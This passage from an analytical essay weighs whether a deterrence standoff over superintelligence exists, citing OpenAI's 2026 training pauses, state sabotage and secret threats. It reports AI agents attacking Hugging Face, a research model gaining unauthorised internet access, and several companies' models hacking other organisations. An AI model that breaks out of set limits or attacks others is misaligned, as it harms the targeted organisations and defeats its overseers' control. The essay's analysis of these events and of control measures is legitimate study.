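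OpenAI has twice paused some of its work. On 18 August 2026, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described the second pause and new precautions such as training without a live internet connection.

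These pauses are evidence of restraint. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, but in reality OpenAI did interrupt its research for that reason. Its leaders were willing to stop, and the race left them enough room to do so.

The two pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, however. Even if every American company had stopped completely for that long while Chinese companies carried on, the United States would have lost about a seventh of a six-month lead. In fact only OpenAI paused, and in August it paused only part of its training. A company that accepts a two-week delay to fix a fault might not accept a two-year delay to solve a deeper problem.

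OpenAI also stopped for a quite different reason from the one MAIM relies on. Its models had broken out of the limits it set for them, and it stopped to repair those limits. Something similar might happen again after a worse accident. But a company shows this kind of restraint only after it notices that something is wrong, and OpenAI missed early warning signs of the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether anyone has threatened or sabotaged an AI project

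No government is publicly known to have sabotaged, or threatened to sabotage, a rival's frontier AI project (one at the leading edge of the technology), and none has published a doctrine for doing so. Private writers have proposed such attacks, as Yudkowsky did in *Time*.

A few events resemble a state attacking a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence. Iran bombed Amazon's data centres and threatened others, but it was already at war and wasn't trying to stop a superintelligence. American officials accuse China of stealing AI technology, which China denies. Theft would be espionage, the mildest of the escalating actions that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and it would help the thief catch up instead of holding back the victim. Several AI companies' models have hacked other organisations, but no government ordered those attacks.

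If the standoff already existed, some signs of it should be visible. Governments might state or hint at red lines, or forbid their companies to automate AI research and explain that a rival would otherwise respond. Companies might tell investors that they were holding back because foreign sabotage could destroy a training run worth billions of dollars. None of this has become public. In their published accounts of their talks, the two governments discuss incidents and human control but mention no limit on either country's research.

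### What the public wouldn't see

Sabotage may be happening in secret, as it was in Iran before anyone found Stuxnet. A company that discovered an attack might keep quiet to avoid alarming customers, and its government might do the same to avoid having to retaliate.

Threats can also be secret. An American or Chinese official could have delivered a warning about superintelligence through private channels like those Kennedy used to sound out Khrushchev. Such a warning could work without being made public, because only the decision-makers have to know about it. But they would then have to restrain companies with thousands of employees, which would be difficult to do for long without someone learning the reason.

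The absence of public evidence therefore makes a standoff less likely but does not rule one out. Suppose someone initially put the chance of a secret standoff at 50%. If such a standoff would have had a 50% chance of staying hidden until December 2026, the lack of any sign should lower that person's estimate to about 33%. Someone who thought such secrets nearly always leak should lower it much further.

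Restraint is just as hard to attribute to deterrence. No company is known to have started a full intelligence recursion, but current AI systems probably can't run one, so no company has had to give one up. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, and OpenAI stopped because its own models misbehaved. Better evidence would be a company that could start a recursion and wanted to, but didn't because its government feared what a rival would do.
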